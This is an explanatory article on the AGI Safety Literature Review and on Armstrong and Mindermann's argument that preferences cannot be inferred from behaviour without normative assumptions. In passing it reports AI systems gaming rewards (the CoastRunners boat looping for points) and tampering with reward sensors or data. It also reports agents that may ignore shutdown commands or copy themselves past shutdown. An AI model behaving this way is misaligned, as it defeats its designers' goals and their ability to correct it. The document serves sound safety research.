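# The AGI Safety Literature Review on value learning and the unidentifiability of preferences

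## What the review says about learning human values

Tom Everitt, Gary Lea and Marcus Hutter's *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) surveys research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks. It covers how a machine could learn what people want. Programmers can rarely specify this in full, so much of the research looks for ways to infer it from what people do. But people make mistakes, and an observer who sees only their behaviour has to decide which parts of it were mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), which the review covers in a single sentence, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that a person's behaviour reveals nothing about what the person wants unless the observer assumes something about how the person errs.

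Everitt and two colleagues, all of the Australian National University, wanted to provide "an easily accessible and up-to-date collection of references" for a young field. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy had surveyed the field in 2014, and the literature had grown a good deal since. The shorter version of the review fills nine pages in the survey track of the 2018 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), filed under reinforcement learning and the ethics of AI. The extended version, posted to the preprint server arXiv in May 2018, has the full list of references. Since the aim was to collect references, most papers get a sentence or less in either version, so a short mention doesn't mean the reviewers thought a result unimportant.

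### Where value specification stands among the problems

By comparing the research agendas of several organisations, including OpenAI, DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Everitt and colleagues arrived at seven clusters of problems:

- Value specification: how to get an AGI to work towards the right goals.
- Reliability: how to make an agent that keeps pursuing the goals its designers gave it.
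- Corrigibility: whether an agent will cooperate when people try to fix an error in its design.
- Security: how to make an agent robust against adversaries.
- Safe learning: how an agent can avoid fatal mistakes while it is still learning.
- Intelligibility: how to build agents whose decisions people can understand.
- Societal consequences: the legal, economic, political and military effects of AGI.

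They add some less studied problems, such as agents that make copies of themselves which keep running after the original has shut down.

Value specification is first on the list, and some of the other items presuppose it. Making an agent pursue its goal reliably does not make it safer if the goal is badly chosen. Everitt and colleagues do not expect good goals to emerge as systems get smarter. They rely on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that essentially any level of intelligence is compatible with any type of goal. On this view, a highly intelligent system with the goal of making paperclips would use its intelligence to make paperclips and would not come to find the goal silly. Researchers disagreed about how hard it is to specify the right goals. Bostrom argued in 2014 that it is much harder than one might naively think, the computer scientist Ernest Davis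 criticised his argument, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI defended it.

### From written rewards to learned ones

The discussion of value specification starts from reinforcement learning, which Everitt and colleagues considered in 2018 to be the most promising framework for building AGI. In reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, R(s, a), which assigns a number to each action a in each situation s. The agent tries actions, receives these rewards, and adjusts its policy, which specifies what it does in every situation, to collect as much reward as it can over time. The reward function therefore represents the agent's preferences and the policy represents its behavior, and the designer has to hope that the numbers capture what he or she intended.

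Reward functions often fail to capture what their designers want. The review's example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a report on an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course. According to an article from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, the agent found a sheltered lagoon with three targets and circled there endlessly, hitting them repeatedly. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and went the wrong way, but still scored more than it could have by finishing the course. The learning algorithm worked as intended, but the designers had used points as a proxy for winning the race. DeepMind's researchers called this problem reward gaming, and Anthropic uses the broader term specification gaming for systems that satisfy their training objective in ways their developers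 did not intend. Everitt and colleagues warn that analogous failures in an AGI could cause severe catastrophes.

One possible way around the problem is to let the machine learn the reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does this by starting with the observed actions of an expert, usually a person, and searching for a reward function that would explain them, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a policy.

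The review's example of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is teaching an agent to fly a helicopter. Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) had a human pilot fly a radio-controlled helicopter, and used the flights to infer a reward function and a model of how the helicopter moves. A reinforcement learning algorithm then searched for the way of flying that scored highest on that reward function. This led to the first successful autonomous performance of four aerobatic manoeuvres on a real radio-controlled helicopter, including a forward flip and a sideways roll. Everitt and colleagues add that the agent flew better than the pilot it had observed.

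Replaying the pilot's control movements could not have achieved that, because it would have repeated the pilot's slips. A reward function leaves out the slips and keeps the aim, which a machine may then pursue more accurately than its teacher. In later work, Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) got a helicopter to perform "chaos", often considered the hardest aerobatic manoeuvre, from an expert's demonstrations of in-place flips alone. This depends on assuming that the pilot is skilled and trying to fly well, so that a wobble counts as a slip and a completed flip counts as the aim. The assumption is easy to overlook with a helicopter because everyone takes it for granted.

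Everitt and colleagues also note that poor training data will produce a poor reward function. When training ends before the agent goes into use, the data may not cover situations it meets much later, a problem called distributional shift. This is a reason for the agent to keep learning while in use, so they turn next to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016.

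In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the person and the machine act at the same time in the same environment, and the machine learns the person's reward function as they go. This lets the person teach as well as perform. For example, a pilot might demonstrate a turn by flying it slowly and with exaggerated movements, even though this is a poor way to fly it. A machine that took every action for the pilot's best effort would conclude that the pilot likes slow, exaggerated turns. Under CIRL, the machine can treat the action as a demonstration, so the pilot can teach without misleading it. The AGI Safety Literature Review also credits CIRL with producing agents that interpret reward functions less literally, which avoids some of the problems with hand-written ones.

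### Why actions need an assumption about rationality

A machine can also learn from people's judgements instead of their actions. In a method that Paul Christiano and colleagues published in 2017, a person rates short video clips of an agent's behaviour against each other. If the person consistently gives low ratings to clips in which the agent falls off a cliff, the learned reward function will assign a low reward to falling. Everitt and colleagues regard this as closely related to learning from actions, because choosing action a over action b roughly means preferring the futures that follow from a to those that follow from b.

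According to the AGI Safety Literature Review, ratings of clips concern events that have already happened, while an action in CIRL typically gives information about which future events the person would like. An observer can infer what future a person wants from an action only if the person chose it at least somewhat rationally. If someone boards the wrong train, their action reflects where they think the train is going, not a wish to end up where it actually goes.

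People do not always choose rationally. Everitt and colleagues cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on systematic biases in human judgement, and conclude that a naive application of IRL or CIRL risks inferring the wrong reward function. Random errors tend to average out over many observations, but a systematic error goes the same way every time, so further observation only makes it look more deliberate. If the helicopter pilot comes out of every roll a little to the left, the flight data are the same whether the pilot wants to finish there or has a bad habit.

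One remedy is to describe the bias in advance and build it into the inference. Owain Evans and colleagues did this in 2016 for some human-like irrationalities, and Everitt and colleagues cite their method as a response to the problem. The review then cites Armstrong and Mindermann for the point that, unless the observer makes assumptions about the type of irrationality, "nothing can be learned about the reward function".

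The review contains nothing more on the subject. Neither version includes a proof or an outline of one. Neither discusses whether a general preference for simple explanations might be enough for an observer to infer preferences, an idea that Armstrong and Mindermann examined and rejected. The review also doesn't use their term "normative assumptions", which means the assumptions an observer needs to infer preferences from behaviour. They hold that nobody can deduce these assumptions from observations alone.

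On Armstrong and Mindermann's account, observing more human behaviour would not be enough to establish "the type of irrationality", because calling behaviour an error already assumes something about what the person wanted. The review's single sentence is compatible with this stronger conclusion but does not state it. A reader who knows only the review could therefore underestimate the problem and think psychologists could supply the assumption by studying how people err.

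Readers can also easily miss that the sentence refers to the *Occam's razor* paper, because the extended version of the review lists it under an earlier title, "Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy", with the date 2017. The conference version cites Armstrong and Mindermann by name and year, but its shortened reference list omits the paper, and a footnote sends readers to the extended version for the remaining references. By December 2018, when the machine learning conference NeurIPS (then called NIPS) took place, Armstrong and Mindermann had retitled the paper after Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simpler explanation. The new title moves the emphasis from the impossibility result that the review reports to the further result about simplicity. One of the reviewers whose reports NIPS (2018) published recommended the same emphasis and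 called the simplicity argument the paper's main novel contribution.

Everitt and colleagues then suggest that learning from stated preferences seems to require weaker assumptions about human rationality, since it may be easier to state one's preferences correctly than to act rationally. They hedge this claim twice and offer no evidence for it. It is plausible in the cliff example, because anyone can say that falling off is bad without planning a route. It is less obviously right when the behaviour is hard to judge. For such cases, the survey mentions a proposal by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues in which two AI systems debate which option is better and point out flaws in each other's arguments, so that a person can make a better-informed judgement.

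### Related passages and the extended version

Human rationality also matters in Everitt and colleagues' discussion of corrigibility. In one approach, which uses CIRL, an agent that is uncertain about its reward function can interpret a person's attempt to switch it off as evidence that being off has the higher reward, which gives it a reason to comply. This works only under some assumptions about how rational the person is and how uncertain the agent is. If the person is likely to choose badly, the agent may ignore the command, and researchers have disagreed about whether this is desirable. The review does not link this debate to Armstrong and Mindermann's result, but the two are closely related. How far an agent should trust a shutdown command depends on how its user tends to err, and if that result holds, the agent cannot work this out from the user's behaviour alone.

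In both versions of the review, Everitt and colleagues discuss the danger that an agent will tamper with the data from which it learns its reward function, so that it learns a reward that is easy to collect. Everitt and other co-authors had found in 2017 that the human action data used in CIRL are much safer in this respect than the reward signals of standard reinforcement learning, although CIRL also has worrying failure modes. Both versions also cover agents that seek human approval for each action, the side effects of optimising an incomplete goal, and parallels in economics.

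Only the extended version covers morality and human-inspired designs as value-specification topics. Everitt and colleagues observe that machine learning may partly spare designers from choosing between moral theories, but that the choice of data and algorithm may influence which theory the machine ends up with. The human-inspired designs include emulating the brains of particularly moral people, which Bostrom and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky have criticised as less safe than it sounds. Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay make a more modest proposal. They observe that human values rest largely on neural circuitry that all mammals share, and suggest giving a machine these mammalian values as a prior, that is, as its assumptions about what people want before it sees any evidence. The machine would then infer the details from human behaviour. Everitt and colleagues recommend the idea as a way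 to use knowledge of the brain without the risks of copying one.

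## The argument that behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences

Someone walking past a doughnut shop goes in and eats a doughnut. She may love doughnuts, or she may care about her health and have given in to temptation. An onlooker sees the same behaviour either way. The example is based on Owain Evans and colleagues' *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), in which a simulated walker heads for a vegetarian café but eats at a doughnut shop on the way.

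Armstrong and Mindermann describe such a person with a reward function, R, and a planner, p. The reward function represents what she wants and takes values from −1 to 1. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, π, and includes all her skill, habits, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour if p(R) = π, meaning that someone with those wants and that way of acting on them would do exactly what she does.

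A planner specifies how a person would act under every possible reward function, including ones she doesn't have. Nobody can observe how she would act if she wanted something else, because she acts only on the wants she has.

### The theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann give their observer a person's complete policy, which specifies what she would do in any situation, whereas real observers see a few actions and have to guess the rest. Their observer already knows how she would act on a full stomach or with a friend watching, and what she would say about it afterwards. As Armstrong points out in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, more data could not help this observer, who can already predict all of it.

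Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function, including R. So her behaviour is compatible with wanting doughnuts, wanting health, or wanting to be as ill as possible. Everitt and colleagues cite this result in their review.

Observation does still rule things out. Suppose she faces a single choice, going in or walking on, and has one of two reward functions, which favour doughnuts and health respectively. There are four possible planners: one picks the favoured action, one picks the other action, one always goes in and one always walks on. That makes eight pairs. Once she goes in, four pairs remain:

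- She wants the doughnut and acts on it.
- She wants health and does the opposite.
- She wants the doughnut, but would have gone in anyway.
- She wants health, but would have gone in anyway.

Her action rules out half the pairs, including both that contain the planner that always walks on. But each reward function is still compatible with two planners, so an observer who considered all eight pairs equally likely beforehand would still put the chance that she wants the doughnut at 50%. Adding situations and reward functions doesn't change this, as long as their number is finite, because every reward function is compatible with the same number of planners.

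An observer could start with different odds. Most people doubt that anyone systematically does the opposite of what they want, so they take her going in as good evidence that she likes doughnuts. But they held that doubt before they saw her, and her behaviour cannot confirm it.

### Four explanations of one doughnut

The planner in the proof is crude, and there are other ways to reach an absurd conclusion. Armstrong and Mindermann single out three compatible pairs, which they call degenerate, that an observer can build mechanically from the policy without understanding the person. The table compares them with a reasonable pair, using illustrative numbers for the person who values her health.

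| Explanation | Reward for going in | Reward for walking on | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She values health and gives in to temptation | −0.3 | 0.3 | Adds 1 for any sweet food within reach, then picks the highest total |
| She wants nothing (indifferent planner, zero reward) | 0 | 0 | Follows π, whatever the reward function |
| She wants exactly what she does (greedy planner) | 1 | 0 | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
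| She wants the opposite of what she does (double negation) | −1 | 0 | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |

In the reasonable pair, going in totals 0.7 and walking on totals 0.3, so she goes in. If she cared more about her health, with rewards of −0.8 for going in and 0.8 for walking on, the totals would be 0.2 and 0.8, and she would walk on. This planner makes mistakes, but its choices still depend on what she wants.

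The greedy pair uses a reward function that gives 1 to whatever action the policy prescribes in a situation and 0 to every other action. The double negation puts a minus sign in front of both the greedy planner and its reward function. For any planner p, the negated planner −p treats a reward function R as p would treat −R, so the two signs cancel and the behaviour stays the same. This works on any compatible pair, so the reasonable pair also has a negated version, in which the person values being unhealthy but plans as if they valued the opposite.

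These differences would change what a machine trying to help her should do. If she values health, it should keep her away from the shop, and if she wants exactly what she does, it should take her there. If she wants nothing, it has nothing to help her with. If the double negation is right and she always chooses the opposite of what she wants, it should keep her away from the shop, but also from her breakfast, her friends and everything else she chooses.

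Economists who estimate preferences from choices have encountered something similar to the greedy pair. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trivial reward function that always fits observed behaviour perfectly: the logarithm of the probability that the person takes each action. If she goes in nine times out of ten, going in gets a reward of about −0.1 and walking on gets about −2.3. Under a standard model of noisy rationality, in which people choose better actions more often than worse ones, these rewards reproduce the nine-to-one ratio exactly but contain no information beyond it.

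### How this differs from the usual ambiguity

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) researchers already knew that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, traced this to several causes. If every action earns the same reward, any behaviour is optimal. Adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, only changes the units, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh considered these ambiguities unavoidable but rather superficial.

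The more serious cause is that the observer has seen the person in too few environments. If she goes into the shop on a cold day, she may only want to get warm. The observer could find out by watching her on a cold day when the doughnuts have sold out. Amin and Singh proved that an observer who can choose the environments can remove this kind of ambiguity completely with a small number of experiments.

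Their proof assumes that the person acts optimally in every environment. Without that assumption, watching her on the day the doughnuts are sold out tells us less. If she walks past, the doughnuts probably drew her in before, but she would walk past whether she loves doughnuts or has a weakness for them. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore present the ambiguity they describe as a further kind, which may remain even after we watch a person perform many tasks.

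Even a clumsy route does not prove that someone made a mistake. The simulated walker could have gone to a nearer doughnut shop, so the route was poor whether the walker preferred doughnuts or the café. But the route was perfect if the walker's reward function favours walking exactly that way.

What an observer can learn also depends on what they assume about the agent's errors. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent that is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the agent's average losses shrink towards zero, they can learn from its behaviour which action it prefers in each situation, but nothing general about how it ranks the others. If they instead assume that the agent is noisily rational, they can estimate its whole reward function, with a guaranteed limit on how far off the estimate is.

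### What a wrong guess can cost

A machine might do well enough with a reward function that is somewhat wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how badly it could do using regret, the value a policy loses, according to a given reward function, compared with the best possible policy. The machine studies the person, then adopts a policy of its own, perhaps in a different environment. The policy's worst-case regret is its regret under the reward function by which it does worst. They prove that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy the machine could have chosen.

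The proof pairs each reward function R with its opposite, −R. Let V(π, R) be the expected total reward of the machine's policy π under R, and best(R) the highest expected total of any policy. The regret under R is best(R) − V(π, R). Reversing every reward reverses the total, so the regret under −R is best(−R) + V(π, R). Adding the two regrets cancels V(π, R) and leaves best(R) + best(−R), which is the same for every policy. This sum is also the gap between the best and the worst policy under R, because the lowest expected total under R is −best(−R). For the R that makes this gap largest, the gap equals the largest regret any policy can have under any reward function. Since the policy's two regrets add up to the gap, at least one of them must be at least half of it.

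A single choice between two actions, with rewards between −1 and 1, shows that the bound is exact. If the machine always steers her past the shop, it risks a regret of 2, because walking on might be worth −1 and going in might be worth 1. Always steering her in carries the same risk. If it flips a coin, its expected regret is half the difference between the two rewards, which is at most 1, and no policy can do better in the worst case. Policies are deterministic in Armstrong and Mindermann's formal setting, so the coin flip is only allowed in an earlier version of the theorem that permits random policies.

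That earlier version comes from research on corrupted rewards led by Tom Everitt, the review's first author. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes an imaginary house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The robot might suspect that the shower reward is false and bake cakes instead, but without further information, the cake reward could equally be the false one.

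They called their theorem unsurprising, because if every kind of corruption is allowed, the rewards the robot observes need have no connection to the true ones. Much the same is true of Armstrong and Mindermann's version. It concerns the worst case over all reward functions, including implausible ones, so it does not mean a machine should expect to do that badly. If R is far more probable than −R, pursuing R will usually go well. But both are compatible with everything the person does, so her behaviour alone cannot be what makes R more probable.

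*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) contains a simpler result of the same kind. Suppose two possible worlds would produce identical records of a person but call for different actions. Any procedure that relies only on the records must be wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds, however many records there are. Reliable statements of preference or justified limits on which worlds to consider would separate the two, but someone still has to decide which statements are reliable and which limits are justified.

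### How people read one another

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result with David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. A person's behaviour corresponds to what is, and her reward function to what ought to be. Inferring her reward function from her behaviour requires an assumption about how what she wants affects what she does. The comparison is loose, since people ordinarily think of someone's wants as a fact about that person, not an obligation.

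People still work out what others want all the time. A friend who sees her leave the shop looking guilty has a fair idea of what happened, and she would probably agree with the friend. The friend might even predict that she will take a different street tomorrow.

Armstrong accepts all of this, but argues that the friend isn't relying on behaviour alone. People have similar minds, and they make similar assumptions about what others want and how others err. This explains why they agree so often and their predictions tend to come true. But successful predictions do not show that the assumptions are correct, because every compatible pair predicts the same behaviour.

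One reader objected that a similar argument would prove that computers have no files. A complete physical simulation of a computer would not need to include files as a concept, but files are still real once someone has defined what counts as a file. The objection is closer to Armstrong's view than it seems, since he also thinks that someone has to define what counts as a preference.

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for assumptions that distinguish between pairs of a planner and a reward function that produce the same policy. Because such pairs predict the same observations, no observation can support a normative assumption. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong concludes that these assumptions are part of the definition of a person's reward function, not just a way to discover it. If he is right, the comparison with Hume fits better.

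His main example is regret in the everyday sense. After eating the doughnut, she says, "I shouldn't have done that." To an observer with no assumptions, this is just more behaviour, and it fits the greedy pair because she could have wanted to eat the doughnut and then wanted to say those words. But if the observer assumes that people's expressions of regret are accurate, walking on must have been worth more to her than going in, which rules out both the greedy pair and the zero reward.

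It does not rule out the double negation, which also ranks walking on above going in. Armstrong found the same gap in an example where someone receives either a sword or an iPhone, and says that they are happy with the sword or unhappy with the iPhone. If their words are accurate, they prefer the sword. But they could also be someone who always does the opposite of what they want, and who meant to lie about the sword but failed. Armstrong then lets the person take actions that affect which gift arrives. If they repeatedly try to get the sword and then say they are glad to have it, the simplest explanation is that they are rational. Simplicity can help here because the assumption about regret has already been made.

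The assumption is also only roughly right. A person may thank a beloved relative for a present without meaning it, and a machine that took regret too literally might try to prevent regret instead of giving people what they want. Asking people directly has similar problems, since they lie and misjudge themselves. Programmers could train a machine to spot the lies, but people would have to label the examples, and they may be mistaken too.

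In a sequel with the same main title, *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong looks at why people call some behaviour a bias. In the anchoring effect, people offer less for a product after hearing an unrelated low number, which almost everyone considers a mistake. Armstrong then imagines that the seller insults some buyers and compliments others, and he expects the insulted ones to offer less. In a third version, the buyers also know that the exchange will be broadcast to the world. The behaviour is similar each time, but Armstrong would call the first case a bias, the third perfectly rational, and the second somewhere in between. He thinks that judgements of rationality depend largely on a theory of what shouldn't matter to people, which covers random numbers but may not cover public humiliation.

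### What Alice wants

Armstrong's *Poker example*, which he credits to Xavier O'Rourke, has the same structure in a more ordinary setting. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has to call or fold. In the version that Armstrong and Mindermann use, she has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. He is unlikely to have them, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice may want money, or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to put him in a good mood by letting him win.

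She calls. If she wants money, she must have trusted the odds and expected to win. If she wants Bob, she must have trusted his confidence and expected to lose. She would have folded under the other two combinations of want and belief, so her call rules those out, but it doesn't reveal either her want or her belief by itself.

The hand alone is an example of the ordinary kind of ambiguity, which watching Alice in other situations would probably resolve. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this and suggest seeing what she does when she knows Bob's cards. They add that interpreting her behaviour in those other situations already requires many normative assumptions. Someone could want Bob and yet behave exactly like a lover of money in every situation. Nobody would recognise her as a normal human being, but her behaviour would not reveal that she wanted Bob.

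The observer might do better by examining Alice's internal reasoning. Different procedures can produce the same action, and a policy records only the action. Suppose one version of Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. Another estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below 50%. The natural interpretation is that the first Alice wants to win and the second wants to lose.

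That reading depends on what the parts of each procedure mean. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, Armstrong notes that a step that measures Bob's confidence could be meant to detect either strong cards or bluffing. Knowing whether Alice corrects the estimate in the right direction once Bob shows his cards would help. Evidence about how the mind works may therefore narrow down the possible preferences in a way that behaviour cannot, although it too needs interpreting. Armstrong has also described a machine that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses another. Its entire procedure is known, but the switch might be overriding the machine's preferences or freeing it to act on preferences it already had.

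### The limits of human intuition

In the discussion below his post on assigning values to humans, Armstrong said he still wanted to make IRL work by supplying the missing assumptions. He thinks programmers can often use their own assumptions, and already do so without noticing. For instance, to build a clickbait filter, they have to pick out articles that people are likely to click on but don't really want to read. Clicks are behaviour, but the programmers make their own judgement about people's preferences whenever they label an example.

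Armstrong expects this to work in familiar situations, where most people make similar judgements. He is much less confident about unusual ones, such as people who have altered their own minds, or a world that powerful AI has transformed. Her friend can guess what she thinks of the doughnut, but could guess much less reliably what she would think of a brain implant that removed her taste for sugar. Armstrong thinks evolution left humans with a patchwork of intuitions about preferences, with no single clear concept behind them to extend to new cases. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he called the more general problem model splintering, in which the concepts behind a goal or a reward function break down. He compared it to physicists' discovery that there was no ether.

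A machine could also create unusual situations itself. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements, record their purchases, and infer that they really like the products. Suppose someone starts buying doughnuts every day after a campaign aimed at her weaknesses. She may now want them, or the campaign may have overridden what she wants. Her purchases are the same in both cases, so the machine's designers have to decide what counts as overriding someone's preferences.

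## Whether preferring simple explanations solves the problem

Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10 next, although infinitely many rules fit those four numbers and continue differently. If every continuation were equally likely beforehand, the four numbers wouldn't help predict the fifth. Mathematicians call such results "no free lunch" theorems. The usual solution is to treat simpler rules as more likely. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Everitt, Hutter and Tor Lattimore, who used this approach in 2014 to avoid the no free lunch theorem for optimisation.

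Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity doesn't solve the problem that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. Simplicity is a natural thing to try because this result is a no free lunch theorem, and "She likes doughnuts, so she ate one" certainly seems simpler than "She hates doughnuts and always does the opposite of what she wants". But they argue that the simplest explanations are often the absurd ones.

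Philosophers also disagree about why simplicity should be a guide to the truth. Daniel Herrmann argues that learning theory gives no reason to prefer simpler hypotheses, because algorithms that favour the most complex ones could learn just as efficiently. In *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) reply that Herrmann left out key elements of the theory that rule out such algorithms. They defend the preference for simplicity as a practical basis for learning algorithms. Even if they are right and simplicity works well elsewhere, the problem of identifying preferences would remain.

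### Measuring simplicity

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A few words of code can print a million nines, so that string has low complexity despite its length. A record of a million coin flips almost always has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than that can reproduce it. An observer can use this measure to assign probabilities to hypotheses, halving the probability for every extra bit in a hypothesis's shortest program.

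The length of a program depends on the programming language, but switching from one general-purpose language to another adds at most the length of a translator between them. In most of science the choice of language hardly matters, because enough data will outweigh any fixed difference in length. It matters more for preferences, because all compatible pairs predict the same behaviour, so no amount of data can favour one over another.

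Armstrong and Mindermann accept that someone could design a language in which the reasonable pair is very short, for instance by giving it its own one-letter command. They therefore restrict their claims to reasonable languages, in which basic steps such as picking the highest of several numbers take little code.

### Why absurd explanations are so short

If the shortest program that produces everything the doughnut eater would do is ten million bits long, no compatible pair of planner and reward function can be much shorter than that. A short extra instruction that applies the planner to the reward function turns any compatible pair into a program for her behaviour, so a much shorter pair would give a program shorter than the shortest one.

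The three degenerate pairs are barely longer than this minimum. In the pair with the zero reward, the planner is the ten-million-bit program, and the reward function is one line of code. In the greedy pair, the planner is one line, and the reward function runs the long program to check for her usual action. The double negation adds only a couple of minus signs. If the extra lines take 100 bits, each of these pairs is about 10,000,100 bits long.

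Armstrong and Mindermann show in Proposition 7 that, in a reasonable language, the degenerate pairs are at most a constant more complex than the simplest compatible pair, and that this constant does not grow with the complexity of the person. In Proposition 8, they apply the point about minus signs to the reasonable pair, (p, R). Its negation, (−p, −R), is about as simple, but it assigns the person the opposite preferences.

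### The conjecture about the reasonable pair

Neither proposition settles how long the reasonable pair is. If it were the shortest of all, a search for simple explanations could still find it. Armstrong and Mindermann's Conjecture 9 is that it is markedly more complex than the simplest compatible pairs. They support this with three arguments:

- The reasonable pair is very complicated. Its planner has to describe how a human being plans, forgets and makes mistakes, and psychologists have recorded hundreds of biases.
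- It contains more information than the behaviour does. Her behaviour includes eating the doughnut, while the reasonable pair also classifies this as a mistake.
- Philosophers and economists have tried for years to separate people's preferences from their errors, and have not found a simple method.

An earlier version of the paper makes the argument about information more precise. For each situation, Armstrong and Mindermann take the reward of the person's actual action and subtract the highest reward available. With the illustrative numbers from the doughnut shop, she values going in at −0.3 and walking on at 0.3, so going in scores −0.6. Where nothing sweet is in reach, she may score 0. Scoring every situation this way gives a long, irregular list of her lapses. The degenerate pairs each give the same value in every situation, which is 0 for the zero reward and the greedy pair, and −1 for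 the double negation. A program for the reasonable pair must contain enough information to produce both her behaviour and the irregular list.

In that version, the claim that the reasonable pair is more complex was a theorem, but its proof assumed that the list remains complex even for someone who already has the whole policy. A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper for NIPS called this a strong assumption made without justification. The reviewer also objected that the result weakens as the constant for extra code grows, and that this constant might be large. The reviewer later found the authors' explanation of the assumption convincing and raised the paper's score. The published paper nevertheless presents the claim as a conjecture.

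Armstrong later illustrated the extra information in *Toy model of preference bias and extra information*, where someone bids for chocolate. She would pay €40 for her favourite kind and €30 for the other. If the auctioneer mentions the number 60 beforehand, she bids €10 more, and if he mentions 0, she bids €10 less. This may be the anchoring bias, or she may enjoy naming prices close to numbers she has just heard. The auctioneer also calls milk chocolate "sweet" and dark chocolate "sour". If she prefers dark chocolate, but "sweet" raises her bid by €10 and "sour" lowers it by €10, she will bid exactly like someone who prefers milk chocolate and ignores the words. The words might mislead her, or they might change how much she enjoys the chocolate.

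Armstrong counts six pairs that lead to identical bids, so picking one takes about 2.6 bits (log₂ 6) of information that the bids do not contain. The number of pairs grows quickly with more habits. If each of 100 habits could independently be a bias or a taste, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ pairs, and picking one would take 100 bits.

An experimenter might let the bidder choose which number the auctioneer mentions. Someone who enjoys bidding close to that number would choose 0, so that she can enjoy making a low bid. Someone who knows about her anchoring bias would choose the price she meant to bid anyway, which cancels the bias. To explain that second choice as a taste, the observer would have to add another odd taste, and the bias begins to look like the simpler explanation. In Armstrong's view, it looks simpler only because people already assume a lot about human beings, such as that they want money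 and try to get rid of biases they notice. He compares this to finding the god Thor a simpler explanation than Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, even though a programmer would need far more code for Thor, because Thor has a mind.

In a 2020 talk, Armstrong said that without such assumptions, the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be that people are fully rational, so that every decision anyone has ever made was the best possible one. The chocolate example can't support a claim this strong, because it shows that six pairs fit the bids but not which of them has the shortest program.

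### Kokotajlo's objection

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo objected that the same reasoning would imply that physicists cannot find the laws of nature. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, much as an observer explains behaviour by combining a planner with a reward function. Degenerate pairs are possible here too. The initial conditions could be an empty void, with a single law that specifies the whole history of the world. Or the initial conditions could already contain that history, with laws that do nothing. Each pair is only slightly longer than the shortest description of the history.

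A machine that believed in the void could give dangerous advice. Suppose someone asks it what would have happened if the government had posted its nuclear launch codes on the internet. The machine changes the initial conditions, applies its one law, and gets the same history, so it concludes that posting the codes would have been harmless.

Kokotajlo argued that all three arguments for Conjecture 9 have counterparts in physics, and that none of them shows what it needs to show:

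| Argument about the reasonable pair | Counterpart in physics | Kokotajlo's reply |
|---|---|---|
| It is very complicated | The true laws and initial conditions are complicated too | Human behaviour is also complicated; what matters is whether a shorter program can produce it |
| It contains more information than the behaviour | Laws and conditions also determine what would have happened otherwise | Every way of producing the behaviour contains information that the behaviour lacks, including the shortest way |
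| Nobody has found a simple method of extracting it | Physicists have not finished their search either | Neither group searches by testing every program in order of length |

Kokotajlo wrote that most philosophers of science, including those who doubt simplicity on other grounds, would not give up on it in physics for these reasons.

He then proposed what he called the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, that the reasonable pair is the simplest way to generate the person's policy. This is consistent with Proposition 7. Suppose the shortest program for the doughnut eater's behaviour applies her real planner to her real reward function. Each degenerate pair contains a copy of that program, and therefore the reasonable pair, plus 100 bits of extra code. A prior that halves with each bit would favour the reasonable pair over each degenerate pair by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1.

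But suppose instead that another program produces her behaviour without using the reasonable pair, and is 1,000 bits shorter. The degenerate pairs can use that program, which makes them about 900 bits shorter than the reasonable pair, and the odds become 2⁹⁰⁰ to 1 against it. A difference of 1,000 bits in ten million, or 0.01%, would determine which kind of pair is favoured, and nobody can measure the complexity of a human being nearly that precisely.

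### How Armstrong answered

Armstrong agreed that the propositions have much stronger formal support than the conjecture. He was not very worried about the three degenerate pairs themselves, since two bits of information would exclude them. But other pairs, almost as absurd, would then take their place, and by the time programmers had excluded all of those, they would have specified the reasonable pair by hand.

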